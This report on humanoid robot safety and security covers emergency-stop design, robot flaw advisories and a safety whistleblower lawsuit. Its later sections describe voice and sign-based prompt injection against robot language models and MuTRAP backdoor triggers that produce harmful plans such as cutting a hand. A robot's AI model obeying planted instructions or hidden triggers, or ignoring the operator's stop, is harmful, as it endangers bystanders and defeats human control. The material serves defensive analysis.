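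1X's *Pre-Order Terms* (2025), dated a day later, do not mention teleoperation either. They require customers to accept the privacy policy and limit 1X's liability to the $200 deposit. They also state that product information on the website is a general illustration, not a warranty. Under these terms, a customer could not treat the website's description of Expert Mode as a binding promise.

Customers must accept separate Terms of Sale when they buy the robot, and these may contain proper rules for operators and recordings. People who paid a deposit did so before seeing these terms, but they can get the deposit back until 14 days after 1X invites them to buy.

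### Deliveries and outside tests

Few people outside 1X have been able to check these claims, because NEO has barely left the company. 1X's *NEO Factory* (2026), published on 30 April, announced that full-scale production had begun in Hayward, California, and that customers had reserved the first year's 10,000 robots within five days. The first robots went to 1X employees, who test them at home. Børnich promised that the first customers would get theirs in 2026 but said others would have to wait longer.

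In autumn 2026, NEO was still on pre-order. Market Business News described the delivery dates as company plans, not evidence of widespread use in homes, and there appears to have been no clear report of a customer receiving one. Expert Mode remained part of the offer, and 1X still promised only basic autonomy at delivery. Testing in employees' homes is a reasonable way to find faults, but employees are poorly placed to judge whether a customer could trust 1X's staff.

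1X's privacy policy, pre-order terms and factory announcement mention no outside test, audit or certificate for NEO's security, and neither does the press coverage described here. Failure First, a research directory, noted in mid-2026 that 1X had no public safety white paper. Researchers found Unitree's flaws partly because they could buy the robots, and they will be able to test NEO too once 1X sells it. They could then check whether the blurring happens before video leaves the robot and whether NEO refuses an operator whom the owner has not approved. 1X would have to let an auditor check how it protects its operators' accounts and who watches the recordings, because researchers can't learn either from the robot.

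## Emergency stops kept apart from the AI: Agility, Ghost Robotics and Figure

An emergency stop has to work even after an intruder has got past a robot's logins, keys and owner approvals. Laflamme warned that someone with root access to Unitree's G1 could switch off its collision detection. Any safety program on the movement computer has this weakness, because whoever controls the computer also controls the program. Makers of industrial machinery therefore put safety functions, such as emergency stops and limits on speed or force, on separate, much simpler hardware.

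### A computer that can only stop the robot

The separate hardware is usually a safety controller, also called a safety PLC (programmable logic controller), a small industrial computer that does little except control whether the machine can move. In a typical design, the main computer sends movement commands to each motor, but the motor's electronics also need a permission signal from the safety controller. When someone presses the emergency stop, the controller withdraws the signal and the motors lose power, regardless of the main computer's commands.

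The program in a safety controller is short and rarely changes, so engineers can work through its possible states, which nobody can do with an AI model that has billions of weights. Many safety controllers also have two processors that run the same checks and stop the machine if their results differ. Pressing the emergency stop button usually breaks a circuit that otherwise carries current, so a cut wire has the same effect.

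Separate hardware helps only if the main computer has little control over it. The main computer can safely request a stop or read the controller's status. But if it can also cancel a stop, raise a speed limit or load new software into the controller, an intruder who takes over the main computer can do the same. Even a perfectly isolated controller won't stop an intruder from watching through the cameras, copying the model weights or walking the robot slowly out of the building.

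### Stop messages on a shared network

A button on the robot's body can have its own wires, but a handheld stop or a sensor on a factory gate often has to send its signal over a network that carries other traffic. FSoE ("FailSafe over EtherCAT"), named after a fast network standard for machines, is a set of rules for doing this. It carries emergency stop signals and sensor readings, according to heise online's *Agility Robotics increases the safety of its humanoid robot Digit*. Boston Dynamics lists an FSoE network port for its Stretch warehouse robot, along with ports for web pages and remote login.

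FSoE is designed for networks that sometimes lose, delay, repeat or damage messages. The sender marks each message so that the receiver can tell which connection it belongs to and whether it has arrived in order, and adds a checksum to reveal damage. The receiver discards any message that fails these checks. It also runs a timer that restarts with every valid message. If the timer runs out, the machine stops, even if nobody has pressed a stop button. If the timer is set to 100 milliseconds and a robot walking at 1.5 metres a second loses its connection, it will walk another 15 centimetres before it begins to stop.

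Wireless links can follow the same rule. RoboticsTomorrow's *FORT Robotics Endpoint Controller for Wireless Safety and Control of Machines* (2023), a vendor announcement, describes a device that sends safety commands over any network, including wireless ones. The certification company exida approved it to SIL 3, a grade that allows less than one dangerous failure per 10 million hours of continuous use. FORT Robotics called it one of the few certified wireless products on the market.

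Such grades mainly concern faults and accidents, not deliberate attacks. FSoE on its own doesn't prove who sent a message, because a forger can calculate a correct checksum, as with Unitree's update files. The maker has to add authentication or keep strangers off the network. Boston Dynamics does not explain how it protects Stretch's safety messages or which devices send them.

The timer also lets anyone with a radio jammer stop a wirelessly connected robot. Makers of most machines can accept this because a stationary machine rarely hurts anyone, but a humanoid robot needs power to stay upright.

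### Why a humanoid robot cannot simply switch off

A category 0 stop cuts the machine's power immediately. This suits a factory arm, which is bolted to the floor and has brakes that hold its joints. A humanoid robot balances by adjusting its motors many times a second, so it falls over when it loses power.

A simple model shows how hard it lands. Treat the robot as a rigid, uniform body of mass m and height L that topples about its feet. Its centre of mass drops by L/2, which releases the energy mgL/2, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. All of this energy goes into rotation at an angular speed ω, and a uniform body turning about one end has a moment of inertia of mL²/3. Therefore:

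½ · (mL²/3) · ω² = mgL/2, which gives ω = √(3g/L)

The top of the body hits the ground at ωL, or √(3gL). For a robot 1.7 m tall, that is √(3 × 9.81 × 1.7), or about 7 metres a second (25 km/h). An object dropped from the same height would land at 5.8 metres a second. The robot's head lands faster because the lower parts of the body pass some of their energy to the top. If the robot is already leaning by five degrees when the power goes, a bystander has about 1.2 seconds to get out of the way.

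The robot's mass affects the injury but not the speed of the fall. Agility Robotics' newest humanoid robot, Digit 5, weighs 129 kg and stands 1.81 m tall, according to techAU's *Agility Robotics lifts the cage*. In this model, its fall releases about 1,150 joules, as much as dropping the whole robot from 90 centimetres. 1X's NEO, at 30 kg, would release about 250 joules. A real robot's knees may fold and its joints resist, which would soften the landing, but people standing nearby should not rely on that.

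The alternative is a category 1 stop, which keeps the motors powered while the machine slows to a stop and then cuts the power. According to heise online, Digit's motors stay on until the robot can stop without falling over.

A controlled stop needs working motors, balance sensors and software to coordinate them, and an intruder may control that software. The safety controller can order the robot to sit down and start a timer. If the robot is still standing when the timer runs out, the controller can cut the power, and the robot falls. Isolating the safety controller can therefore guarantee that the motors lose power, but not that the robot lands gently. The maker could put a simple sitting routine on the safety controller itself, but that would make the controller harder to check.

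The timer also lets an intruder move the robot for a few more seconds. A robot that keeps walking at 1.5 metres a second after the stop order covers 4.5 metres in three seconds. Designers can reduce this danger by having the safety controller measure the robot's speed during the stop and cut the power early if it isn't slowing down.

### A standard still in draft

Makers do not yet have an agreed rule for balancing these risks. The proposal for a new standard, submitted to ISO, the International Organization for Standardization, described a gap in the existing ones. The standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes robots that balance actively, the one for industrial robots doesn't cover the risks of moving around, and the one for service robots doesn't cover factories. Agility itself proposed the new standard, according to Automation World's *Agility Robotics' Digit Shows Promise in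 Line-Side Operations*.

The resulting standard, ISO 25785-1, will cover industrial robots that need active control to stay balanced and "could become unstable in the absence of power", according to ISO's *Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*. This includes robots with two legs, four legs or balancing wheels. By June 2026 the standard had reached the committee draft stage, when the responsible committee reviews the text.

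Novanta's *How Global Safety Standards for Humanoid Robotics Are Being Built* (2026) says work on the standard began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, so publication is unlikely before mid-2028. Novanta, whose staff take part in the working group, lists a wider round of comments and voting among the remaining steps. The group wants to define safe outcomes and let makers choose how to reach them. This leaves room for new designs but could make two robots that meet the standard hard to compare. European standards bodies plan to adopt the text, and DIN's *Safety requirements for industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability* gives March 2026 as the start of that project.

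The standard applies only in workplaces that exclude the public or restrict its access, so it would not cover NEO in a customer's kitchen. It also excludes robots whose speed and direction are solely under an operator's control. ISO's summary includes reasonably foreseeable misuse but does not mention deliberate attacks. A separate second part will cover fitting such robots into a particular workplace.

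Agility is helping to write a standard that its own product will have to meet. This is normal, since committees need people who have built the machines. Other manufacturers and safety engineers also sit on the working group. Still, a company that has already chosen a design has an interest in a standard that accepts it.

### How Digit learned to sit down

Agility Robotics began as a small academic research team, and safety was a low priority while it built robots for its own use. Agility's *Built for the Real World* describes how the company changed the emergency stops on its Digit robot after it began selling to industry. The account is unusually frank for a manufacturer's, because it includes a design that created a new danger.

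The third generation of Digit had only a remote emergency stop. Agility then added a safety controller outside the robot, but Digit fell over if the two lost communication. This had the same effect as the usual rule that lost messages trigger a stop, but on a legged robot the stop was itself a hazard. Anyone who could block the connection could presumably have made the robot fall without hacking it.

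Agility then moved the safety controller onto the robot, so that it could step in if the main control system had a software fault or made a bad decision. It also added a category 1 stop, which Digit uses when communication fails or someone orders a stop. Jamming the connection should now bring the robot to a controlled stop. The company gave customers' staff a handheld control pendant so they can intervene. Agility announced the controller and the new stop through Business Wire in March 2025, together with an emergency stop button and FSoE.

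This design suits accidents, but Agility does not explain whether it also works against an intruder. The company has not said whether the main computer can change the safety controller's settings, which computer carries out the controlled stop, what happens if the main computer does not comply, or how the robot authenticates the pendant.

Agility did not consider the new controller enough to protect people nearby, so every Digit working in the field had to stay behind physical barriers, in an enclosure called a workcell. An intruder can't switch off a barrier as they could a computer on the robot, but barriers are expensive and awkward. Daniel Diez, Agility's chief business officer, said that a warehouse cannot surround each of 150 robots with plexiglass walls measuring 10 by 20 (presumably feet), according to Claims Journal's *Agility Unveils Humanoid That Can Work Safely Alongside People*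 (2026).

### Taking away the barrier

Agility unveiled Digit 5 on 15 September 2026 as a robot that can share a floor with people at a safe distance, which the company calls "cooperative safety". The robot uses AI and several sensors to detect people, then moves around them, stops or sits down. It warns them with lights and sounds before it moves. Early access should begin in the first half of 2027, according to techAU.

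Reports differ in how they describe the part that triggers the stop. A Bloomberg article carried by Claims Journal mentions a "software-based safety control mechanism". TechAU describes a separate safety controller, and Punto Informatico's *Agility svela Digit 5* calls it independent. These descriptions are compatible, since a safety controller is a computer that runs software, but they don't specify how much the controller shares with the AI.

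The more important change is that Digit 5's safety controller, which must stop the robot when a person comes too close, depends on a system that involves AI to recognise the person. Agility runs the detection on IGX Thor, an Nvidia computer sold with built-in safety features. If an intruder could make that system miss a person, the controller might not stop the robot, even if the controller itself was working correctly. Someone could also try to fool the cameras without breaking into any computer. The emergency stop button doesn't depend on this detection, so it would still work in both cases, but somebody would have to reach it in time.

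Agility acknowledges that using AI for safety is difficult. It wants to measure how often its models fail and detect failures as they happen, and it plans to monitor deployed robots for conditions that the developers did not expect. But the company has not published figures for how often Digit 5 fails to detect a person. Bloomberg also reports that legged humanoid robots are less predictable near people than similar robots on wheels and pose a bigger safety risk.

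### Who has assessed Digit

According to Agility, Digit's safety controller provides functions that meet performance level d, a grade in the standard ISO 13849. At this level, a safety function may fail dangerously once every 1 million to 10 million hours on average. The grade depends on the design of the circuits, the reliability of the parts and how well the system detects its own faults. It does not measure resistance to attack, because intruders do not cause failures at random.

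Digit has not run long enough for its field record to confirm the grade. It had logged more than 65,000 hours by September 2026. At one dangerous failure per million hours, the expected number in that time is 0.065. Even a safety function ten times worse would probably have produced no failure yet. A clean record would therefore not show that the controller meets the standard, so somebody has to examine the design.

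The best outside evidence is a field inspection of Digit at an online retailer's warehouse. Agility Robotics' *Beyond the Hype* reports that Digit passed an evaluation by a Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratory, a private laboratory that OSHA, the US workplace safety agency, recognises as competent. Such inspections check for mechanical hazards, electric shock and dangers in how people and the machine interact. According to Punto Informatico, Agility claims that Digit 4 was the first humanoid robot to pass such an independent evaluation on a customer's production line.

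Agility has not named the laboratory or published its report. The company also overstates the result when it calls Digit "regulatory-approved". OSHA recognises the laboratory but does not approve robots, and Agility concedes that these evaluations apply only to the site where they take place. With the announcement, Agility lists standards as examples of what a humanoid robot needs to work around people, but it does not state that an auditor has certified Digit to each one.

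An approval earned at one warehouse is also weak evidence about Digit 5, which has different legs, a new computer and no barrier. In June 2026 Agility and Nvidia announced that they would examine the robot's safety software, AI components and cybersecurity in an Nvidia inspection laboratory before a third party gives final certification, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety*. Nvidia supplies the computer and part of the safety software, so its laboratory is not independent. The three standards named in the announcement deal mainly with failures of machines and AI.

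Nobody appears to have published an independent security test of Digit. Surve and colleagues scored it from documents alone. In a useful test, a researcher with root access to the main computer would check whether the emergency stop still works. Agility could run this test in a workcell without revealing how Digit's AI works.

### A stop that strangers could use

Ghost Robotics makes the Vision 60, a four-legged robot for armed forces and security teams. INCIBE's advisory *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (27 July 2026) describes flaws that three Spanish researchers, Víctor Manuel Charro García, Adrián Campazas Vega and Claudia Álvarez Aparicio, found in version 5.5.0 of the robot's controller app. Anyone connected to the robot's internal Wi-Fi could open its administration page without a login, watch through its cameras, steer it and send operating commands, including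 the emergency stop.

INCIBE's *CVE-2026-12989* (2026) classifies the flaw as missing authentication for a critical function and rates its severity 8.7 out of 10. An attacker would first have to join the robot's Wi-Fi, and INCIBE does not describe how difficult that is. If the network has a password, that password is the only protection for these functions, and anyone who knows it can use all of them.

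A burglar could use an unauthorised stop to halt a robot that is guarding a building, and a robot that loses power on a staircase could fall on someone. INCIBE doesn't say whether the Vision 60's emergency stop cuts the power or makes the robot lie down first. In a warehouse, unauthorised stops would mainly cause delays. If an attacker stopped 150 robots at once and each took five minutes to check and restart, one worker would need twelve and a half hours to get them all moving again, and the attacker could then repeat the command.

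Another of the three flaws, CVE-2026-12991, creates the opposite danger. The robot did not check that messages came from its operator or that they arrived unaltered. An attacker on the local network could disconnect the operator, take over the connection and prevent the operator from regaining control. The operator could then press stop on the controller with no effect on the robot. A rule that stops the robot when messages are lost would not necessarily help, because the robot would still be receiving messages from the attacker and could not distinguish them from the operator's without authentication.

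The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-12990, let an attacker with a modified app join a live session without disconnecting the operator, who might not notice. The attacker could intercept video and control some functions.

INCIBE's advisory doesn't rule out another emergency stop on the Vision 60, such as a physical button or a separate safety controller that these commands can't reach. If the robot has one, someone standing nearby could still stop it, though having to approach a hijacked robot is much worse than using a working remote control.

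People should be able to stop a robot without logging in, because a bystander may need to help someone it has trapped against a wall. A button on the robot's body should work for anyone, since whoever can reach it may also be in danger. The maker can pair a handheld remote stop with the robot in advance. The device then uses a secret key to prove its identity in each message, and the person holding it only has to press the button. Restarting needs stricter checks than stopping, because a false restart can set a robot moving next to a worker who thinks it is off. A controlled stop like Digit's also reduces the harm from a false alarm, because the robot doesn't fall.

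The Vision 60 had a similar problem before. OffSeq's *CVE-2025-41108*, an entry on a site that collects flaw reports, describes missing authentication and encryption that could let an attacker hijack the robot. INCIBE assigned the flaw its number in October 2025, with a severity of 9.2, and Ghost Robotics had released no fix when the entry appeared. INCIBE reported no fix for the three newer flaws either, and the advisory's text had not changed when Modern Robotics & A.I. described them on 4 December 2026, more than four months after it was published. Ghost Robotics may have repaired some robots privately, but owners who rely on the public record have no fixed version to install.

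### Gruendel v. Figure AI

Figure AI is a Californian company that builds humanoid robots for factories and homes. Robert Gruendel, its former head of product safety, sued the company on 21 November 2025 in the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to Bloomberg Law's *Figure AI Worker Sues Over Firing After Raising Safety Risks* (2025). He claims that Figure dismissed him for raising safety concerns.

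In his complaint, Gruendel alleges that he warned Brett Adcock, the chief executive, and Kyle Edelberg, the chief engineer, that the robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull. Mike Kalil's *‘Skull-Cracking Force’*, a blog post based on the court filing, attributes the claim about skull fractures to tests of the Figure 02 model. Gruendel also alleges that a malfunctioning robot cut a gash a quarter of an inch (6 mm) deep into a steel refrigerator door.

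The claims about management concern a safety plan that Figure had asked Gruendel to prepare for a presentation to two prospective investors, according to Thubron in *AI robots with the power to crush skulls?*. Gruendel says he warned the executives not to weaken the plan afterwards. He alleges that Figure "gutted" it the same month it closed the investment round, and that this could amount to misleading the investors. The round valued Figure at $39 billion, according to Ngo (2025) in *Engineer says he was fired after warning Figure AI’s robot could*.

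Gruendel says Figure dismissed him in September 2025, days after his last complaint, and gave a vague "change in business direction" as the reason. Figure says it dismissed him for poor performance. It calls his allegations falsehoods and has promised to discredit them in court. Gruendel is asking for damages and a jury trial.

| Point in dispute | Gruendel's allegation | Figure's public answer |
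|---|---|---|
| Reason for the dismissal | Retaliation for safety warnings | Poor performance |
| Safety plan shown to investors | Figure gutted it after using it to win them over | A general denial |
| Danger of the robots | Force enough to fracture a skull; a gash in a steel door | A general denial |

Figure reportedly gave two different reasons for the dismissal, first a change in business direction and later poor performance, and a court may want to know why its explanation changed. But only Gruendel's side reports the first reason. The timing also fits either account, since a company may already have decided to dismiss an employee when he complains.

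The robots' strength alone would not prove that they were badly designed. Many industrial robots could fracture a skull, and their makers rely on barriers, speed limits and emergency stops to prevent it. The refrigerator incident would be better evidence about Figure's safety functions if it were clear how it ended. Neither Thubron nor Ngo reports whether someone pressed an emergency stop, whether the robot stopped by itself, or whether anyone was close enough to be hurt.

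The alleged change to the safety plan should be easier to establish. Figure's internal records would probably show what the investors saw, what the company later cancelled and who made that decision. A company may have good reasons to revise such a plan, such as its engineers finding a better method. The records could also show whether Figure replaced the measures it dropped.

A lawsuit can make such documents public, which testing a purchased robot cannot, but this one does not appear to have done so yet. No ruling, settlement or trial has been publicly reported, so Gruendel's allegations and Figure's denial remain untested.

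## Attacks through speech, images and training data

Many humanoid robots use a language model to turn spoken requests into actions. The model may treat speech from anyone in the room, or any text in view of the robot's cameras, as a command from the owner, even if the owner's app requires a login.

A language model receives the maker's standing instructions, the owner's request and a description of the surroundings together, and nothing reliably separates the instructions from the rest. Attackers can exploit this by planting text that the model then follows, a technique called prompt injection. Programmers can repair the similar fault in Unitree's Wi-Fi set-up by neutralising special characters, but commands in ordinary language contain no such characters. A driverless car, for example, should obey "turn left" on a road sign and ignore it on a poster, but it can distinguish the two only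 by context.

News reports often use "hijacking" for attacks that differ greatly in seriousness. If planted words make a robot perform a forbidden action, restarting the robot or clearing the conversation will usually end the effect. If the words give an attacker root access, the attacker can change the robot's software, and the change may survive a restart. A model corrupted before delivery brings the attack into every robot that uses it, and the owner may never notice.

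### Root access by voice

Darknavy, a security company based in Singapore and Shanghai, demonstrated a takeover by voice at GEEKCon, a Shanghai hacking contest, in autumn 2025. Shipei Qu and Zikai Xu used a spoken command to take control of a Unitree humanoid robot costing about 100,000 yuan ($14,200) and then infected others through it, according to Fanatical Futurist's *Cascading Chinese cyber attack uses a single voice command* (2025), an article on a personal website. The flaw was in the robot's AI agent, the program through which a language model operates the robot.

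The infection probably spread between robots over wireless links rather than by speech. OODA Loop's *Single voice command exposes humanoid robots to hijacking and cascading attacks* mentions both wireless links and voice commands, and an attacker with root access to one robot can use its radios to attack others nearby, as the Bluetooth takeovers showed.

Qu, Xu and Xiao reported in *Skynet Starter Kit*, their talk at the CCC congress in December 2025, that one spoken or typed sentence was enough to get past the agent's restrictions and run code as root. According to heise's report on the talk, *39C3*, the G1 uses OpenAI's ChatGPT model to interpret speech, and the researchers' sentences got it to run operating system commands.

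A language model only produces output for other programs to use, so it can't give anyone root access by itself. Some program on the robot must have run that output with full privileges. Engineers can fix this mistake even if the model remains easy to mislead. Laflamme's later attack on the G1 EDU also went through the chat component, but it exploited a fault in how the component handled file names, as Хакер reports, and he did not have to mislead a model.

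Speech normally carries only across a room, but typed text can be sent from further away. Qu and colleagues combined their sentence with the flaw in Unitree's cloud to reach robots over the internet. They could then open a root shell, watch the camera feed and use the speaker.

The talk also included a video of a G1 punching a test dummy when it heard a codeword. The researchers had first altered the robot's motion software, so the video shows what someone who already controls that software can make the robot do, not what a passer-by can achieve by speaking one sentence in the voice attack. Unitree had hidden the software behind a custom layer of about 80 instructions, partly to keep buyers of the cheaper G1 Air from unlocking movements reserved for other versions, and the researchers needed two weeks to work through it.

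Darknavy also attacked the G1 through its handheld remote control, without using a language model. The remote's radio link was unencrypted, and the only obstacle was a two-byte setting with 65,536 possible values. At ten guesses a second, an attacker could try them all in under two hours. According to heise, Unitree said it could fix this flaw only in its next generation of hardware. heise does not report a fix for the voice attack.

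There is good evidence that the voice attack worked, but its success rate is unclear. Darknavy showed it at a contest and described it at a congress, but neither the talk's abstract nor the press accounts give the number of attempts. Language models can respond differently to the same words, so a sentence that worked on stage may fail at other times. Yicai Global's *Robots Can Be Hacked in Minutes, Chinese Cybersecurity Experts Warn* reports that Qu took control of a Unitree humanoid robot in about a minute in a separate demonstration for a reporter.

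The number of robots at risk is also uncertain. According to heise, the researchers put G1 sales at more than 50,000, about nine times the total for all humanoid models in Unitree's prospectus. If the prospectus is right, an attacker who hijacked every one would control thousands of robots rather than tens of thousands.

### Commands from the surroundings

In August 2026, a team called BT6 showed "kinetic prompt injection" at Black Hat USA, a security conference. *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian trade report, describes how the team tested Unitree's four-legged Go2 with two versions of Gemini Robotics-ER, a Google model for robots. In these tests, the team used only the robot's normal camera and microphone, without stealing a password or changing the firmware.

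In one BT6 experiment, people spoke near the robot, and the model treated their words as part of its situation. The robot could then behave more aggressively. The team compared its behaviour before, during and after the speech. In another experiment, the team held up a QR code containing an instruction to find a person in black shoes, run up to them and jump. The robot's behaviour changed noticeably after it read the code.

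BT6 sorts the failures by what happens to the operator's control. The robot may move in ways that conflict with its task or safety rules, follow the attacker's words instead of the operator's, or ignore, delay or reinterpret what the operator says next. In the last case, the operator could no longer rely on saying "stop", which is why a hardware stop that does not pass through the model matters.

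These results belong with forbidden actions, because BT6 did not need root access to produce them. The same presentation separately covered ordinary flaws that could let an attacker run code on the Go2 over the local network, Wi-Fi or Bluetooth. BT6 found a command that turns off obstacle avoidance and a skill whose name refers to attacking people, though the name alone does not establish what the skill does. Antipov gives no number of trials or success rate, and results from a Google model on a Go2 are weak evidence about the AI that other makers put in humanoid robots.

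Attacks that place text in a camera's view have been measured best on drones and cars. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text can hijack AI enabled robots* (2026) describes work led by Alvaro Cardenas and Cihang Xie on signs that a robot's model reads as instructions. Their method, CHAI, searches for the most effective words, then adjusts the sign's colour, size and position. The Decoder's *A printed sign can hijack a self-driving car* reports that in a simulated emergency landing, a sign made a drone choose a crowded roof over an empty one 68.1% of the time. The attack succeeded 92% of the time in a simulator that updated the drone's view as it moved, and 81.8% of the time in tests on the driving model DriveLM.

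Simple signs often had no effect, so an attacker would usually have to design one for the specific target. The driving result is still worrying, because the model recognised the pedestrians in front of the car and selected the dangerous turn anyway, which better vision would not have prevented.

For robots that use ROS 2, *RIPA* (Dorzhiev, 2026) tested injections through the sensors on five language models, with 100 runs for each variant. The stage demonstrations lack this repetition. With 100 runs, an observed success rate of 50% has a margin of error of about ten percentage points, while a single success on stage is compatible with almost any rate.

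### A trigger planted before delivery

An attacker can also tamper with the model long before anyone speaks to the robot. In *MuTRAP*, Al Nahian, Altaweel and colleagues (2025) planted hidden trigger words in the models that plan a household robot's tasks. The planner produced normal plans unless a trigger was present, in which case it produced a plan that the attacker had chosen, such as picking up a knife and cutting a person's hand.

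The attack exploits a cheap way of adapting a large language model to a particular job. The maker leaves the main model unchanged and trains a "soft prompt", a short sequence of numbers that goes in front of every request. If F is the main model, P the soft prompt and x the request, the normal plan is:

y = F(P ⊕ x)

Here ⊕ means joining the parts together. The attacker trains P so that adding a trigger τ gives the harmful plan y′ instead:

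y′ = F(P ⊕ x ⊕ τ)

Training reduces the errors on both kinds of request at once, so the soft prompt becomes both useful and dangerous. The attacker needs to supply the training data or have access to the tuning process, but doesn't have to alter the main model or touch the robot. Someone must later get the trigger into a request, which is easy if the robot takes requests from strangers.

In the main tests, the researchers added two triggers to a tenth of the training examples for each of seven open models. The triggers worked 97.3% to 100% of the time. On requests without a trigger, the models avoided the harmful steps at least 99.4% of the time.

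The success rate gives partial credit. If a harmful plan has three steps and the model produces two, the plan scores 67%, even if the missing step is the one that hurts someone. The lowest success rate was 97.3%. If every plan had three steps, at most about 8% of them (3 × 2.7%) were incomplete, and at least about 92% contained every harmful step. The attack is therefore still very effective when only complete plans count as successes.

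Using many triggers makes the attack harder to find, but randomly chosen trigger words work badly in large numbers. In a test with ten such words, the model also produced the harmful plan for up to 71.6% of requests that contained some other odd word, which would soon expose the attack. Al Nahian and colleagues instead chose the triggers with an optimisation method, which cut this rate to 2.5%. Even the weakest of their ten triggers worked 97.5% of the time.

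A buyer would have trouble noticing the attack from the robot's ordinary work. On six chores in a simulator, all five models tested had a slightly higher average success rate after the attack than before. Llama-2-7B, for example, rose from 68.8% to 70.7%. Results on single chores moved in both directions, and Llama-2-7B fell from 96.9% to 61.5% on one of them, but a buyer would need a clean copy for comparison to tell that anything was wrong.

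The researchers also ran a harmful plan on a real robot, an arm on a wheeled base with a toy knife and a toy hand. They do not say how many physical runs they made. DeGeurin (2026) reports in *AI-powered robots can be tricked into slicing off fingers* that they presented the work at the robotics conference IROS in 2026. The headline makes the demonstration sound more advanced than it was. None of the seven models had more than 8 billion parameters, and the researchers could not test closed commercial models. The attack could plausibly work on a humanoid robot with a much larger planner, but this is unproven.

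The assumption about access is realistic. Adnan Siraj Rakin, one of the researchers, says in Gadget's *Secret trigger words can make robots dangerous* that many robot companies do not train their own language models and may buy one from a supplier with more computing power or knowledge of the field. Secure boot would not protect these companies, because they would sign the corrupted soft prompt themselves.

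### Confirming who is speaking

A robot can compare a speaker's voice with a recording of its owner and refuse commands from anyone else. The maker has to choose how closely the voices must match. A stricter threshold keeps out more strangers but also rejects owners who have a cold. If a robot in a shop hears 500 people a day and wrongly accepts one in 100, five strangers a day could give it orders. An attacker might also play a recording of the owner's voice or imitate it with AI.

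A stronger defence would be to ask the owner to confirm risky commands on a paired phone, as NEO's owners can do for remote operators. This would be slower, so it suits commands like opening the front door better than ones like fetching a glass.

Verifying who is speaking does not stop attacks through signs and QR codes. It also fails if the owner reads out a planted sentence or an unfamiliar trigger word without knowing its effect. The robot therefore needs to limit what any speaker can make the model do.

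### Limiting what the model may call

The maker can give the language model an allowlist, a fixed list of functions such as walking to a named room or picking up an object, and reject every other request. The program that receives the model's requests has to enforce the list, along with limits on values such as speed. Writing "never run system commands" in the model's instructions is much weaker protection, because it leaves the decision to the model that the attacker is trying to mislead.

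NVIDIA gives similar advice for AI agents that write software. It tells developers to assume that prompt injection will succeed, restrict the agent's commands to an allowlist, isolate fully autonomous agents and require human approval for sensitive actions. The same reasoning applies to robots, but the advice includes no measurements on them.

An allowlist of commands with no route to the operating system should have stopped Darknavy's sentence from gaining root access, even if it misled the model completely. The list on a robot like the Go2 should also leave out the command that switches off obstacle avoidance. The maker can gain a lot by removing commands, without having to improve the model, and the list blocks a legitimate request only when the owner wants a function that is missing.

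The same measure does little against forbidden actions that combine permitted functions. A kitchen robot, for example, has to be able to find, hold and use a knife. *PROTEA* (Altaweel, Al Nahian et al., 2026) describes a robot that pours bleach into a cup, puts the cup on a table and later serves coffee in it. Each function is useful, and the plan is dangerous only because of the order in which the robot uses them and the objects involved.

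1X says NEO has a limit on picking up sharp things, which would rule out the knife. Whether a misled model could get around this limit depends on which program enforces it, and the company does not appear to have said.

### Checking each plan before the robot moves

PROTEA, from the same laboratory as MuTRAP, uses another language model as a judge. The judge receives the plan and a description of the room, and can stop the robot before a harmful step. The simplest version checks the whole plan at once. The full version first removes objects that the plan does not involve from the description, then checks one action at a time. After each accepted action, another language model call updates the description, so that later checks reflect changes such as a cup now containing bleach. A ten-step plan therefore needs about 20 calls, which adds delay.

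To test the judges, the researchers took 750 harmless household plans and inserted harmful behaviours from a set of 91, including fire hazards, poisoning and throwing away important items. They put the steps of a harmful behaviour together in the easy cases and separated them with at least five harmless steps in the hard ones. Each of six language models judged each plan once with each method.

| Judge | Harmful plans caught, whole plan | Alarms that were false, whole plan | Harmful plans caught, step by step | Alarms that were false, step by step |
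|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 94.0% | 9.8% | 92.4% | 19.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 85.5% | 3.7% | 85.6% | 24.6% |
| Grok-3-mini | 95.5% | 7.1% | 94.6% | 31.1% |

With the more elaborate method, these three judges caught about as many harmful plans but raised many more false alarms. They stopped robots for approaching a rubbish bin, switching a light on after another went off, or throwing away clean towels. The method helped the other three models. When they read whole plans, Llama 3.3 caught 78.7% of the harmful ones, Mixtral 53.2% and Phi-4 50.7%, and all three caught considerably more when they worked step by step. A maker has to test its own judge, because a method that improves one model can make another worse.

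The false alarms would be more of a problem in a home than the table suggests. The share of alarms that are false depends on how many harmful plans the judge sees, and a home robot should see very few. If harmful and harmless plans were equally common in the test, the share of harmless plans that a judge stops is:

false alarm rate = R(1 − P)/P

Based on the share of harmful plans it caught and the share of its alarms that were correct, Grok-3-mini wrongly flags 7.3% of harmless plans when it reads whole plans and 43% when it works step by step. An owner who asks for 20 harmless chores a day would face one or two wrongful stops with whole-plan checking and eight or nine with step-by-step checking. Among 1,000 plans with a single harmful one, whole-plan checking would still raise about 73 false alarms. Owners who get used to dismissing false alarms may dismiss a real one too.

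It is also unclear how well the judge would work against a determined attacker. Altaweel and colleagues tested it on plans with harmful steps they had inserted, not on plans from a model corrupted with MuTRAP. A plan that openly ends with cutting a hand resembles their easy cases, so a good judge would probably stop it. An attacker who knew about the judge would choose a subtler harm, such as putting important items in the rubbish, which was already the hardest kind to detect. The researchers also assume that the judge is trustworthy, but a maker that used one supplier's model for both planning and judging might install the same hidden trigger in both.

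Other systems check plans against fixed rules. RoboGuard, which Altaweel and colleagues describe, adapts general safety rules to the robot's surroundings and removes steps that break them. Such rules are predictable, but people have to write them and they transfer poorly to new kinds of work. All these checkers also need a readable plan. 1X's World Model turns a generated video into movements, so it would not produce a list of steps for a judge like PROTEA's to check. Safety would then depend more on fixed limits on speed and force and on the separate stop circuit.

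### Testing models from outside suppliers

A maker that buys a planning model could test it for hidden triggers, but trying every possible trigger would take too long. MuTRAP's triggers consist of two tokens, the short pieces of text that language models process. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens has 2.5 billion ordered pairs, and testing them at one second each would take 79 years.

Detection tools therefore look for indirect signs. Some search for an unusually strong link between certain words and one fixed output, and others try to reconstruct the trigger from traces that the poisoned examples left in the model. Al Nahian and colleagues, who designed the MuTRAP attack, argue that spreading the attack over many triggers weakens both kinds of tool because no single link stands out. This prediction is reasonable, but they did not test the tools against MuTRAP.

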